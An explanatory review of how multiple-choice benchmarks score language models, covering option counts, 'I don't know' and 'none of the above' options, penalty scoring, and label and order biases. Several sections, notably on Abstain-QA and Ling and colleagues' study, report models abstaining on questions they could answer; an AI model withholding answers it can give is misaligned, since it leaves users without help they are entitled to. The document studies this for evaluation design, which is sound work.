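In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compared 5 answer options with 11 on 300 math word problems and 300 deduction problems. The last option was always "Something else". The math results below come from a version in which that option was never correct.

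Pramodya, Nelki and colleagues (2025), in *SinhalaMMLU*, took five-option questions from Sri Lankan school-leaving exams and removed one wrong option at random.

Guo and colleagues trained two small models on MMLU-Pro questions cut to 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 options, then tested each trained version at all five option counts.

If models either knew an item or guessed uniformly, accuracy at one option count would predict accuracy at another. The last column of the table shows this prediction, calculated by deriving K/N from the starting accuracy and adding the share of correct guesses expected at the new option count.

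| Experiment | Model | Options | Starting accuracy | New accuracy | Predicted |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lee and Son, hard lists | Gemini 3 Pro | 4 → 100 | 98.8% | 85.7% | 98.4% |
| Lee and Son, hard lists | EXAONE 4.0 | 4 → 100 | 81.2% | 14.0% | 75.2% |
| Khan and colleagues, staff requests | Laya, fine-tuned | 2 → 12 | 97.2% | 86.0% | 94.9% |
| Song and colleagues, math | GPT-4o | 5 → 11 | 91.3% | 91.7% | 90.2% |
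| Song and colleagues, math | Gemma 7B | 5 → 11 | 67.3% | 45.7% | 62.9% |
| Pramodya and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 → 4 | 60.1% | 66.1% | 62.6% |
| Pramodya and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 5 → 4 | 22.4% | 26.8% | 27.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 10 options | 2 → 10 | 77.0% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 2 options | 2 → 10 | 80.3% | 52.4% | 64.5% |

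Results differ across experiments on whether the number of options matters beyond its effect on chance accuracy. The prediction based on chance accounts for all of the 18-point fall in accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B trained on ten options, but for 6 points of the 67-point fall for EXAONE 4.0.

### Why the results differ

Much depends on the distractors. In Lee and Son's task, every added sentence is another chance to see an error where there is none. With lists of simpler sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still scored 99.0% at 100 options and EXAONE 4.0 scored 71.4%. With the full range of sentences, they scored 85.7% and 14.0%. (Another table in the paper gives 82.7% for Gemini 3 Pro.)

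The longer lists of options also changed the ranking. With four options, HyperCLOVA X Think scored 92.6% and another Korean model, A.X 4.0, scored 89.0%. With 100 options, their scores fell to 21.2% and 56.6%, respectively.

A long list also makes a long prompt, so Lee and Son tested the effect of length by adding irrelevant text to the prompts. This had little effect on most models, which suggests that the number of similar candidates was the main difficulty, but HyperCLOVA X Think did much worse when the added text was in English. It and EXAONE 4.0 also favored sentences near the top of the long lists, so their guesses were far from uniform. The results come from one narrow task and only 30 faulty sentences.

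Choosing from a longer list can itself be difficult. In Song and colleagues' math test, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 12 points between 5 and 11 options, but the share of problems with correct reasoning fell by less than 2. GPT-4o showed no significant difference on math. On the deduction problems, the number of options made a significant difference for all five models, which generally did better with 5. The experiment dates from late 2024, and newer models may handle long lists better. *CLEAR* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that each added distractor lowered accuracy, even for GPT-5.2, which scored over 90% with one distractor.

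Pramodya and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of partial knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong on 39.9% of the five-option questions. Removing one of the four wrong options at random would remove its chosen answer on a quarter of these, or about 10% of all questions. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points with four options, so Claude's next choice was right about 60% of the time, assuming its other answers didn't change. The same calculation gives 23% for Llama 3.1 70B, close to the 25% expected from picking at random among four options. The correction therefore works fairly well for Llama, which had almost no relevant knowledge, but poorly for Claude, which had partial knowledge.

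The number of options used in training also affects scores. Llama 3.1 8B trained on two options scored 3.3 points higher on two-option questions than the version trained on ten, but 6.2 points lower on ten-option questions. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to the number of choices it was trained on. Which version ranked higher would depend on the test's option count, although both started from the same model and the same questions.

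Distractor quality also affected what the models learned from two-option questions. On the ten-option test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.2% after training with the most tempting distractor for each question and 49.4% after training with the least tempting. For Qwen2-7B, the scores were 47.0% and 39.9%.

### A fitted option-count law

Khan and colleagues looked for a formula that would predict the fall in accuracy. They used nested lists, so every longer list contained all the options of the shorter ones. Their law concerns the odds of a correct answer, meaning the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones:

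odds with k options = (odds with two options) / (k − 1)^c.

Extra options would have no effect if c were 0, and every new distractor would compete as strongly as the first if c were 1. The fitted values lay between 0.68 and 0.88, and the researchers suggest 0.75 as a working figure. The values are probably below 1 because a few confusable distractors cause most of the errors and the others add little. The strength of the strongest distractor predicted errors better than the number of distractors that could beat the right option in a two-way comparison.

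Suppose a model's accuracy is 95% with two options, which gives odds of 19. With ten options and c = 0.75, the odds fall to 19/9^0.75 ≈ 3.7, or an accuracy of about 79%. If the model either knew the answer or guessed at random, its accuracy with ten options would be 91%.

The law predicted accuracy well at option counts left out of the fit. When it was fitted on up to 6 options, its average error at 7 to 12 options was 0.6 points, excluding the mixed 35-label set. On a set of 24 labels, its average error at 16 to 24 options was 1.2 points. The exponent from the ticket task also worked for the staff requests, where the researchers needed only the two-option accuracy to predict the rest with an average error of 0.7 points. The law failed on the 35 labels, which came from five different tasks. With c at about 0.75, it predicted 64% accuracy for the fine-tuned model at 35 options, but the measured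 accuracy was 54%.

The exponent c describes only Laya's results on these tasks, whose texts and labels a language model produced. Lee and Son's results allow a rough comparison with chat models. On the hard lists, the drop in score between 4 and 100 options implies c ≈ 0.75 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is close to Laya's range, but 0.52 for A.X 4.0, 0.94 for EXAONE 4.0 and 1.10 for HyperCLOVA X Think. Because c varies between models, evaluators can't use the law to convert a model's scores between tests without measuring c for that model.

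### What the experiments recorded about non-answers

None of the five experiments reports correct, incorrect and non-answer outcomes separately at each option count. Lee and Son scored each response as right or wrong. Guo and colleagues scored badly formatted answers as zero, the same as wrong ones. Laya always picks an option, and so did the open models in Pramodya and colleagues' test, which used option probabilities.

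Song and colleagues sorted flawed responses by the kind of error. For Llama 3 8B on five-option questions, about 10% of the flawed responses stopped midway, and another 5% contained wrong reasoning and selected no option. They did not publish the same breakdown for 11-option questions.

The experiments therefore can't show whether models abstain more when the list is longer. Some of the measured falls in accuracy may also come from missing or unreadable answers instead of wrong choices. Exams for people sometimes record wrong and missing answers separately. *Retrieval practice and spaced learning*, a study of Dutch medical sciences students, reports the percentages of correct, false and missing answers for every question, on exams scored with the same 1/(k − 1) deduction.

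## Offering "I don't know" or "none of the above" as an option

Abstentions are easier to count when the answer list includes an option such as "(E) I don't know", because the scoring program can read that choice like any other. Scoring by option probabilities, which otherwise never produces a non-answer, can then record one too. Evaluators add several options of this kind, which differ in meaning.

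### Three options that look alike

"I don't know" is normally a non-answer because it describes the model's own state. "Cannot be determined" and "none of the above" can be correct or incorrect, because the first means that the available information doesn't settle the question and the second means that the right answer isn't among the options.

The first of three invented items is "What is the capital of Australia?", with Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra as the options. The second is the same question with Perth in place of Canberra. In the third, the only information given is that Mia flew to Australia, and the question is whether she landed in Sydney, Melbourne or Perth.

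| Option chosen | Canberra listed | Canberra missing | Mia's flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Non-answer | Non-answer | Non-answer |
| "Cannot be determined" | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |
| "None of the above" | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |

"None of the above" is incorrect for Mia's flight because she may well have landed in one of the three cities.

The two kinds of option also affect the chance level differently. "None of the above" and "cannot be determined" are substantive options and count toward k, so four cities plus "none of the above" give k = 5 and a chance level of 20%. "I don't know" doesn't count toward k. A program that picks at random from four cities and "I don't know" will, on average, answer 20% of questions correctly and 60% incorrectly, and abstain on 20%, so an abstention rate of 20% on such questions is not in itself a sign of caution.

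Each item in BBQ, the bias test in the HELM collection, describes two people from different social groups and asks a question about them. The options are the two people and a phrase such as "not enough information", which means that the passage doesn't settle the question. In half of the items, this third option is correct, and a model that names a person has guessed, perhaps from a stereotype. In the other half, an added sentence settles the question, and the correct answer is one of the people.

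"Unknown" is therefore correct on the open passages and incorrect on the others, and k is 3. An evaluator who counted every "unknown" as a non-answer would treat correct answers as failures. But a model that always chose "unknown" would score 50%, well above the chance level of 33%, whatever the passage said. Reporting the two halves separately would reveal this, because the model would score 100% on the open passages and 0% on the others.

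### Abstain-QA and its combined option

*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan et al., 2025) tested six models of the GPT-4 generation on Abstain-QA, a set of 2,900 questions. Each question has five options, one of which is "I Don't Know/None of the above". The researchers made that option the correct answer in half of the questions by replacing the right answer with a plausible wrong one.

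The questions include 1,000 from Pop-QA on simple facts about people and works, and 1,000 from ten MMLU subjects. The researchers wrote the other 900, which are about the ragas (melodic scales) of South Indian classical music.

The standard prompt offered the combined option without comment. Another version warned that any wrong answer could have "extreme negative impacts" and told the model to choose the combined option if it had the slightest doubt or the right answer seemed to be missing. An extreme version added that the user would go to prison over mistakes. The researchers ran each version with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

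The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the six models. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions on answerable questions are calculated from the published rates.

| Questions | Prompt | Answerable: right / wrong / abstained | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pop-QA | Standard | 91% / 1% / 8% | 84% |
| Pop-QA | Warning | 87% / 0% / 13% | 98% |
| MMLU | Standard | 77% / 21% / 2% | 26% |
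| MMLU | Warning | 75% / 22% / 3% | 39% |
| MMLU | Warning and reasoning | 79% / 13% / 8% | 59% |
| Ragas | Standard | 48% / 44% / 8% | 33% |
| Ragas | Warning and reasoning | 33% / 14% / 53% | 85% |

On simple facts, GPT-4 Turbo nearly always abstained when the answer was missing. On unanswerable MMLU questions with the standard prompt, it chose a wrong option 74% of the time, only slightly better than the 80% expected from random guessing among the five options. Combining the warning with the reasoning more than doubled its abstentions on these questions without reducing its correct answers on MMLU. On questions about ragas, the same prompt made it abstain on over half of the answerable questions.

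A high abstention rate on unanswerable questions therefore means little without the rate on answerable ones. With the warning, Mistral 7B abstained on 71% of the unanswerable MMLU questions, more than GPT-4 Turbo did in any condition, but it also abstained on 57% of the answerable ones. That is a gap of 14 percentage points, compared with 51 for GPT-4 Turbo with the warning and reasoning.

Stronger pressure didn't always make models abstain more. On unanswerable Pop-QA questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained 16% of the time with the standard prompt, 66% with the warning and 21% with the threat of prison. The researchers suggest that the longer text was too complex for the weaker models.

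Combining "I don't know" and "none of the above" in one option makes it impossible to count correct, incorrect and non-answer outcomes separately. When the right answer is missing, a model may choose the option because it knows the answer and can't find it, which is correct, or because it has no idea, which is a non-answer. When the right answer is present, the choice is either a non-answer or a false claim that the answer isn't listed, which is incorrect. Madhusudhan and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that in every case the model refrains from giving a candidate answer, which is the behavior they wanted to measure. That is a fair defense of their abstention rate, but the rate doesn't show whether GPT-4 Turbo recognized its ignorance of ragas or wrongly believed that the right raga wasn't listed.

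### Removing the right option from solved questions

A model that picks a wrong option after the correct one is removed may never have known the answer. To rule this out, Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, first asked each model every question three times with the correct option present. They then removed that option and looked separately at the questions the model had answered correctly all three times.

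They started from 1,237 ten-option math questions in MMLU-Pro and discarded 119, 47 because the key was doubtful and 72 because another option could also pass as correct. One question, for example, asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. The key is "1:04", but the options also include "15:60". Without this filtering, some correct answers would have been marked wrong.

In the main version, the scoring rule in the prompt gave 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for the reply "ABSTAIN". The prompt also included the sentence "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN." No choice was correct, so no reply could earn the 4 points. They were included so that the scoring rule wouldn't reveal this.

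| Model | Accuracy with the right option | Abstained once it was gone | Picked a leftover option on questions solved three times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 85.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 79.3% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 90.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 69.0% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 89.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 47.8% | 45.5% |

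Every model sometimes picked a wrong option on questions it had reliably solved, even though the prompt had told it what to do in that situation. Accuracy was a poor predictor of how often this happened. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash had almost the same accuracy, but Claude picked wrong options on these questions about twice as often.

Qwen3-8B's good result is overstated because Kim and Jung left incomplete and unreadable responses out of the abstention rate, and these made up 23% of the model's total. Across all questions, it abstained on about 68%, picked one of the remaining options on 8%, and gave no usable reply on the rest. The share of incomplete responses rose from 6% to 21% when the correct option was removed, perhaps because the model kept checking its work until it ran out of tokens.

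Kim and Jung also varied the penalty and the instruction. In one version of the instruction, they gave only the scoring rule and told the model to maximize its expected score. In another, they added "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN." The table shows how often four of the models abstained.

| Model | Rule only, −1 | "If you are unsure", −1 | "If none is correct", −0.5 | "If none is correct", −1 | "If none is correct", −2 |
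|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 75.2% | 76.8% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 67.9% | 66.5% | 89.2% | 90.1% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.8% | 48.9% | 69.2% | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.4% | 29.5% | 46.8% | 47.8% | 47.8% |

The size of the penalty made almost no difference, although the three penalties correspond to confidence thresholds of 11%, 20% and 33%. The wording of the instruction mattered much more, perhaps because a model that has just solved the problem isn't unsure of the answer. An instruction about being unsure then doesn't clearly apply, while one about missing answers does.

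Two of GPT-5-mini's responses show how the mistake happens. In one, it correctly calculated the sum of a series as 1.58198, found that this wasn't listed, and chose 1.618 as the closest option. In the other, it stated that the answer was 3, noted that 3 wasn't listed, and decided the question must have meant a related problem whose answer is 6. In both cases it treated the list as evidence that one of the options had to be right. At a penalty of 1 this could be rational, because a model that assigned even a 21% chance to a misprint in the question would maximize its expected score by picking the most likely option. The penalties in this experiment are too low to rule out this explanation.

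Models also need space to work out the answer before they can detect that it is missing. When Kim and Jung asked for the answer without explanation, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's abstention rate fell from 84% to 18%, and its accuracy on the original questions fell from 97% to 55%.

Some results depended on the parser, the program that extracts the answer. Under a strict parser that accepted only the exact requested format, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on the original test fell from 95.3% to 70.9%, but its abstention rate barely changed, from 69.0% to 69.3%. Unreadable replies counted as wrong in the original test but were excluded from the denominator of the abstention rate. For GPT-4.1-nano, the strict parser lowered the share of leftover picks on reliably solved questions from 45.5% to 34.7%, partly because fewer questions then qualified as solved. The other four models in this comparison had the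 same results under both parsers.

The problem may be worse outside mathematics. On 340 four-option questions from many MMLU subjects, GPT-5-mini abstained only 53.5% of the time when the correct option was removed. Those questions differ from the math set in several ways, so the comparison is only rough.

### Choosing the least wrong option

Models may make these errors because they rank the options against each other without judging whether any of them is true. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on questions that each model had answered correctly with the options in every possible order.

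GPT-4o chose "None of the above" on 60% of the MMLU questions where it replaced the right option, while Llama 3 70B chose it on only 23%. The models also judged each option as a separate statement to accept or reject. Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the right statements but rejected only 42% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 95% of the right statements and rejected 73% of the wrong ones.

The researchers took questions that the models had got wrong and asked for every option that could be correct. When GPT-4o selected more than one, its selection included the right option 90% of the time on MMLU. When the researchers instead replaced its original wrong choice with meaningless text, GPT-4o found the right answer on 41% of the questions.

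Another possible explanation is that models tend to agree with any statement they are shown. They may also have learned that "none of the above" is seldom the right answer in real exams. But avoiding that phrase can't explain every error. In another test, the researchers replaced the right option with meaningless text and told the model that it could reply "no answer". GPT-4o still picked a wrong option about 40% of the time.

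If the ranking explanation is right, the correct count (C) is the number of questions on which the model ranked the right option first, including some where it would also have accepted a distractor. The incorrect count (I) then includes questions on which the right option came a close second. Adding "none of the above" is a stricter test because it measures whether the model would reject all the other options.

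### Medical questions with a missing fact

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, removed information from the question rather than removing an answer option. They took about 2,000 medical exam questions and had GPT-4.1-mini delete the fact that mattered most for answering each one. They then compared four versions of each question: the original and the version without that fact, each with and without an added abstain option.

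The researchers measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which turns a model's option probabilities into a set of plausible options. The cutoff for inclusion is chosen on separate questions so that the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. A larger set means the model is less certain. Adding the abstain option enlarged the sets more than deleting the crucial fact did, and the researchers conclude that offering abstention matters more than the missing information. Part of the effect may be mechanical, since the abstain option can itself enter the set.

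Models still abstained far too rarely. Human annotators reviewed 49 questions that were each missing a fact and judged that a clinician would hold off answering 38 of them. The Qwen models tested abstained on 5 of those 38, and on 2 others that a clinician would have answered.

The design probably discouraged abstention. The basic prompt told models that only one option was correct and asked them to make their "best effort" to select it. The researchers also kept the original answer key after deleting the fact, so guessing the original diagnosis from incomplete evidence counted as accurate and abstaining did not. By the logic of BBQ, the correct answer to such a question should have been the abstain option.

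### Scoring the whole distribution

Conformal prediction uses the probabilities of all the options, not just the chosen one. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, turns the same information into a score. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the right option, w the total for all wrong options, and d the probability of "I don't know". In its basic form, the Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) is

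DCS = (p − w) × (1 − d).

The score runs from −1, for complete confidence in wrong options, to 1, for complete confidence in the right one. Complete confidence in "I don't know" scores 0. A more general version multiplies p and w by adjustable weights, which serve as the reward and the error penalty.

Burns illustrates the score with two models answering a question whose right answer is C.

| | A | B | C | D | "I don't know" | DCS |
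|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hedges toward errors | 31% | 27% | 40% | 1% | 1% | −0.19 |
| Hedges toward abstaining | 15% | 5% | 40% | 1% | 39% | 0.12 |

Both models choose C, so both earn full marks under accuracy and under any error penalty. Burns objects that threshold scoring treats all answers on the same side of the threshold alike and ignores how the remaining probability is distributed. The objection has force because one of these models came within a percentage point of abstaining, while the other put 59% of its probability on wrong answers and chose C only because no single wrong answer received more probability.

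But an evaluator can get much of this information without seeing any probabilities. Suppose each model answers the question many times, choosing options in proportion to the probabilities in the table. Per 100 attempts, both models give 40 correct answers, but the first gives 59 wrong answers and 1 abstention, while the second gives 21 wrong answers and 39 abstentions. With an error penalty of 1, the average score is p − w, which is −0.19 for the first model and 0.19 for the second, so ordinary penalty scoring separates them too. This method requires many more calls to the model.

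DCS needs access to a model's probabilities, which is a serious obstacle. Machcha and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of their study because OpenAI doesn't expose these probabilities. Burns tested six open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The probabilities also describe the model before it has written any reasoning, and the comparisons of letter probabilities with written answers showed that the two can disagree.

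DCS doesn't reward honest probabilities either, as Burns acknowledges. Suppose a model's confidence is 60% in one option and 40% in the other. If it reports those figures, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, but if it puts all its probability on the first option, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Burns aimed to reward abstaining over confident errors, not to elicit accurate probabilities. But a model trained to maximize the score would learn to report full confidence above the threshold and abstain below it, which would erase the hedging that the score is meant to detect.

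The score also depends on the number of options. A model that spreads its probability evenly over k options and gives none to "I don't know" scores (2 − k)/k, which is 0 for two options, −0.5 for four and −0.8 for ten. This may partly explain why all six models had negative averages on half of the 12 benchmarks, while their averages on the two-option tests were mostly close to zero.

Burns' results show why the three counts remain useful alongside DCS. The paper also reports accuracy and a score with an error penalty of 1, which together give the counts. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B got 67.8% right and 32.2% wrong, so it never abstained. On PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physics, it got none right and none wrong, so it chose "I do not know" every time. Its DCS on PIQA was 0.014, which does not show that it declined every question. Burns attributes the 0% accuracy to a failure to understand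 the format. The form of the added option may have contributed, because it was a question mark on MMLU and a full sentence on PIQA.

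## Questions with two options

Two-option items come in two forms. In a true/false item, the model judges whether a single statement, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", is true. In a paired item, it chooses the correct answer from two options, such as Sydney and Canberra. Both have a chance level of 50%, but the true/false item can be harder because the model has no second answer to compare with the first. In the earlier experiment on choosing the least wrong option, Llama 3 70B accepted most of the wrong options when it judged them one at a time.

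In true/false items, a model may favor one of the two words, and because the words mean the same thing on every item, this bias can affect the whole test. In paired items, the letters A and B have no fixed meaning, but a model may still favor the first or second answer.

With only two options, whenever a model's answer is wrong, the other option is right. If a model is right on 30% of its answers, switching them all would therefore raise that to 70%. Because of the 1/k floor, a coherent model's first choice has at least a 50% chance of being right, so abstaining can improve its expected score only if the penalty L is above 1. A model that is 55% sure gains 0.10 points per answer on average at L = 1 and loses 0.80 at L = 3.

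### Scores below 50%

A score below 50% on a two-option test looks as if the model has learned the opposite of the truth. Accuracy alone can't establish that. Four invented models each get 30 of 100 true/false items right:

| Behavior | C | I | U | Accuracy | Selective accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refuses 40 items and guesses on the rest | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30% | 50% |
| Declines 60 items and answers the rest well | 30 | 10 | 60 | 30% | 75% |
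| Believes many common falsehoods | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| Answers "False" to everything, when 70 statements are true | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30% | 30% |

The test compares C with I among the answered items. If all the answers were guesses, C − I would average zero, with a standard deviation of √(C + I). For 60 answers that is about 7.7, so a gap of more than about 15 in either direction would be unusual. The first model has no gap, and its low accuracy comes entirely from refusals. Llama 3.1 8B's 0% on PIQA was an extreme case of this, since it abstained on every question.

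Even a large gap doesn't prove inverted knowledge, because the last two models have identical counts. The evaluator can tell them apart by scoring the true and false statements separately. The model that always answers "False" judges all 30 false statements correctly but none of the 70 true ones, whereas a model with inverted knowledge would fall below 50% on both. A scoring program that swaps the two labels also produces low scores on both, so the evaluator should rule that out first.

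### Bias towards a label

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, separated a preference for the word "No" from a belief that something is false. They asked each question twice, once for a "Yes" or "No" and once as a choice between two statements with the same meanings. Their measure is

Δ = accuracy on items whose answer is no − accuracy on items whose answer is yes.

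If a model answers everything and both kinds of item count equally, it gives the negative answer on (1 + Δ)/2 of the items. An unbiased model would do so on about 50%.

The researchers first sorted the questions by whether each model seemed to know the answer, believe a wrong one or have no relevant knowledge. The table shows the share of negative answers for the first and last groups, calculated from their published averages over seven datasets.

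| Model | Knows the answer: statements | Knows the answer: yes/no | No knowledge: statements | No knowledge: yes/no |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 55% | 42% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56% | 67% | 63% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 43% | 57% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 50% | 42% | 64% |

Three of the four models answered "No" much more often than they chose the equivalent statement, especially when they lacked knowledge, so their guesses on yes/no questions were far from evenly split. A model that always answers "No" scores 50% on a test where the correct answer is "Yes" as often as "No". On an unbalanced test, the score of a model that does not know the answers depends on which correct answer is more common.

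Rewording the question as a choice between "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" reduced the bias in most cases, except for Mistral. Step-by-step reasoning usually increased the bias. In one example, GPT-4o correctly answered "Yes" when asked whether the author of a novel had attended the University of Toronto. When it reasoned first, it named the author, wrote that it knew of no widely available information that he had studied there, and answered incorrectly.

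*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, and found no systematic sign of it. In English, changing a neutral A/B question into a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. All but one model also answered "no" more often when the question asked about disagreement, even though "no" then has the opposite meaning.

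A model that often answers "No" may be biased towards the word itself, towards negative judgments, or both. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) separated these biases by having "Yes" mean that a text was positive in one condition and "No" mean the same in another, with neutral letters as a baseline. The models leaned towards both negative judgments and the word "No". On a true/false test, the comparable check is to ask about both a statement and its negation.

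### Asking each item in both orders

An evaluator can ask each two-option question twice, swapping the order of the options the second time. Each question then has one of three results: right twice, wrong twice or inconsistent. A model that guesses independently each time is right twice on ½ × ½ = 25% of questions, wrong twice on 25% and inconsistent on 50%.

| Behavior | Right twice | Wrong twice | Inconsistent | Accuracy over both orders |
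|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Knows every answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Guesses independently | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first answer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer, which is right half the time | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The last three models have the same accuracy and no knowledge of the subject, but comparing their answers in both orders shows how each one chooses. A model can also be consistent without knowing the subject, since the one that chooses by length always gives the same answer in both orders.

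Suppose a model reliably answers a share s of the items correctly and guesses independently on the others. It is right twice on s + (1 − s)/4 of the items, wrong twice on (1 − s)/4 and inconsistent on (1 − s)/2, so the inconsistent share should be double the share that is wrong twice. Results of 70% right twice, 10% wrong twice and 20% inconsistent fit this pattern with s = 60%. If the results are 70%, 2% and 28%, the model probably favors one position. If they are 70%, 25% and 5%, its wrong answers have stable causes, such as misconceptions or a bias toward a certain style.

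A model may also change its answer for reasons unrelated to order, so a careful evaluator repeats some items unchanged. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which compares pairs of statements in political science studies, an identical request produced the same winner 98.6% of the time. Reversing the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. The model favoured the second statement in the first study but had almost no overall preference for either position in the other. The bias seems to depend on the question, so an evaluator can't measure it once and apply the same correction to every question.

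Language models that judge other models' responses can be much less stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight of them compare responses containing advertising. On average, 31.4% of verdicts were inconsistent when the responses were swapped, and the best judge's rate was 24.4%. These rates shouldn't be compared with the 50% expected from independent guessing, because the verdicts are matters of preference and the judges could also declare a tie.

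When one response in a pair is correct, the chance level depends on how inconsistent verdicts are scored. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang et al., 2024) gave judges 350 pairs of responses to difficult questions, each with one correct response and one containing an error. It presented each pair in both orders and marked contradictory verdicts as incorrect. Under this rule, a judge that never declares a tie would score 25% if it guessed independently each time, and 50% if it guessed once per pair and kept that choice. The paper found that many strong models did only slightly better than random guessing, which means something different under each baseline.

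The order of the options can also determine whether a model answers at all. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated the options on 8,139 items from KoBBQ, a Korean version of the BBQ bias test. On 7.8% of the items, the rotation alone made the model switch between naming a person and abstaining. Yet using a single fixed rotation changed the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points, because switches in opposite directions nearly canceled out.

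### Adding "Unknown" to true/false questions

Ling, Liu and colleagues argue in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025, revised 2026) that an extra option can itself cause abstention. They gave three models 500 items each from two true/false tests of logic. FLD consists of artificial puzzles that take up to 20 steps to solve, and FOLIO has human-written premises in ordinary language. In both tests, half of the chosen hypotheses were true and half false. The models answered once with only "True" and "False" available, and again with "Unknown" added ("Uncertain" in FOLIO).

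| Test and model | Right without "Unknown" | Right / wrong / "Unknown" when offered | Right if the model withheld only guesses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FLD, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 53.0% / 4.6% / 42.4% | 56.8% |
| FLD, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 54.1% / 7.3% / 38.6% | 53.0% |
| FLD, GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 23.2% / 7.4% / 69.4% | 23.8% |
| FOLIO, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.0% | 75.4% / 5.2% / 19.4% | 74.0% |
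| FOLIO, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 88.0% | 79.2% / 5.4% / 15.4% | 76.0% |
| FOLIO, GPT-5.4-nano | 84.2% | 72.0% / 5.8% / 22.2% | 68.4% |

Adding an "Unknown" option to two-option questions reduced accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it on 34.5% of the items. The same addition had little effect on four-option questions from ARC, MMLU, MedQA and LogiQA, where the models chose "Unknown" on 0.2% to 7.4% of the items and accuracy fell by an average of 1.2 points.

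The name of the option had little effect on the abstention rate. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" worked as well as "Unknown", and the unrelated words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" changed the rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's output described using "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty". Replacing the labels with letters and moving the extra option to another position also changed the overall rate only slightly, although the KoBBQ result shows that the rate can stay stable while the answers to many individual items change.

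The models didn't choose "Unknown" at random. They chose it 85.1% of the time on other items, where it was the correct answer. When the researchers repeated the items on which a model had abstained, it abstained again on all three attempts for 66.1% of them. Abstention rose with the number of proof steps, but it could exceed 20% even on puzzles that took one to three steps.

Larger models were less affected. The researchers tested four sizes of Gemma 4, each before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning raised both accuracy and abstention in the two smaller sizes, but in the two larger ones it raised accuracy with little extra abstention. In Olmo-3-7B, offering "Unknown" as an option sharply raised the probability of that answer only in the last 8 of 33 layers. The effect was largest in the version with supervised instruction tuning and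 smallest in one tuned only with reinforcement learning. Ling and colleagues suggest that training rewards a model equally for abstaining on impossible questions and on difficult ones, so the model learns to abstain whenever the option appears.

A partner company ran the commercial models on its own servers. According to a note in the paper, they performed very differently from the public versions, so the model names may be misleading.

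### How many withheld answers did the models know?

Ling and colleagues conclude that the models abstained on questions they could answer. Their main evidence is that the models, when asked again without the extra option, correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on. The researchers treat anything above 50% as evidence of ability.

But by the correction for guessing, an accuracy of 66% with two options means that the models could have given only 66 − 34 = 32% of the withheld answers without guessing. Ling and colleagues make the same calculation in an appendix and call the result a strict lower bound, which is too strong because the second attempt also helped the models. It gave them another chance to reason out the answer, with a prompt that said they could do so and asked them to pay more attention. Some may have found a proof that they had missed the first time.

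The original runs suggest an even smaller known share. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points, and the models abstained on 34.5% of the items. If their other answers stayed the same, they had answered about 57% of those items correctly before "Unknown" was available. The same correction then gives a known share of about 15%.

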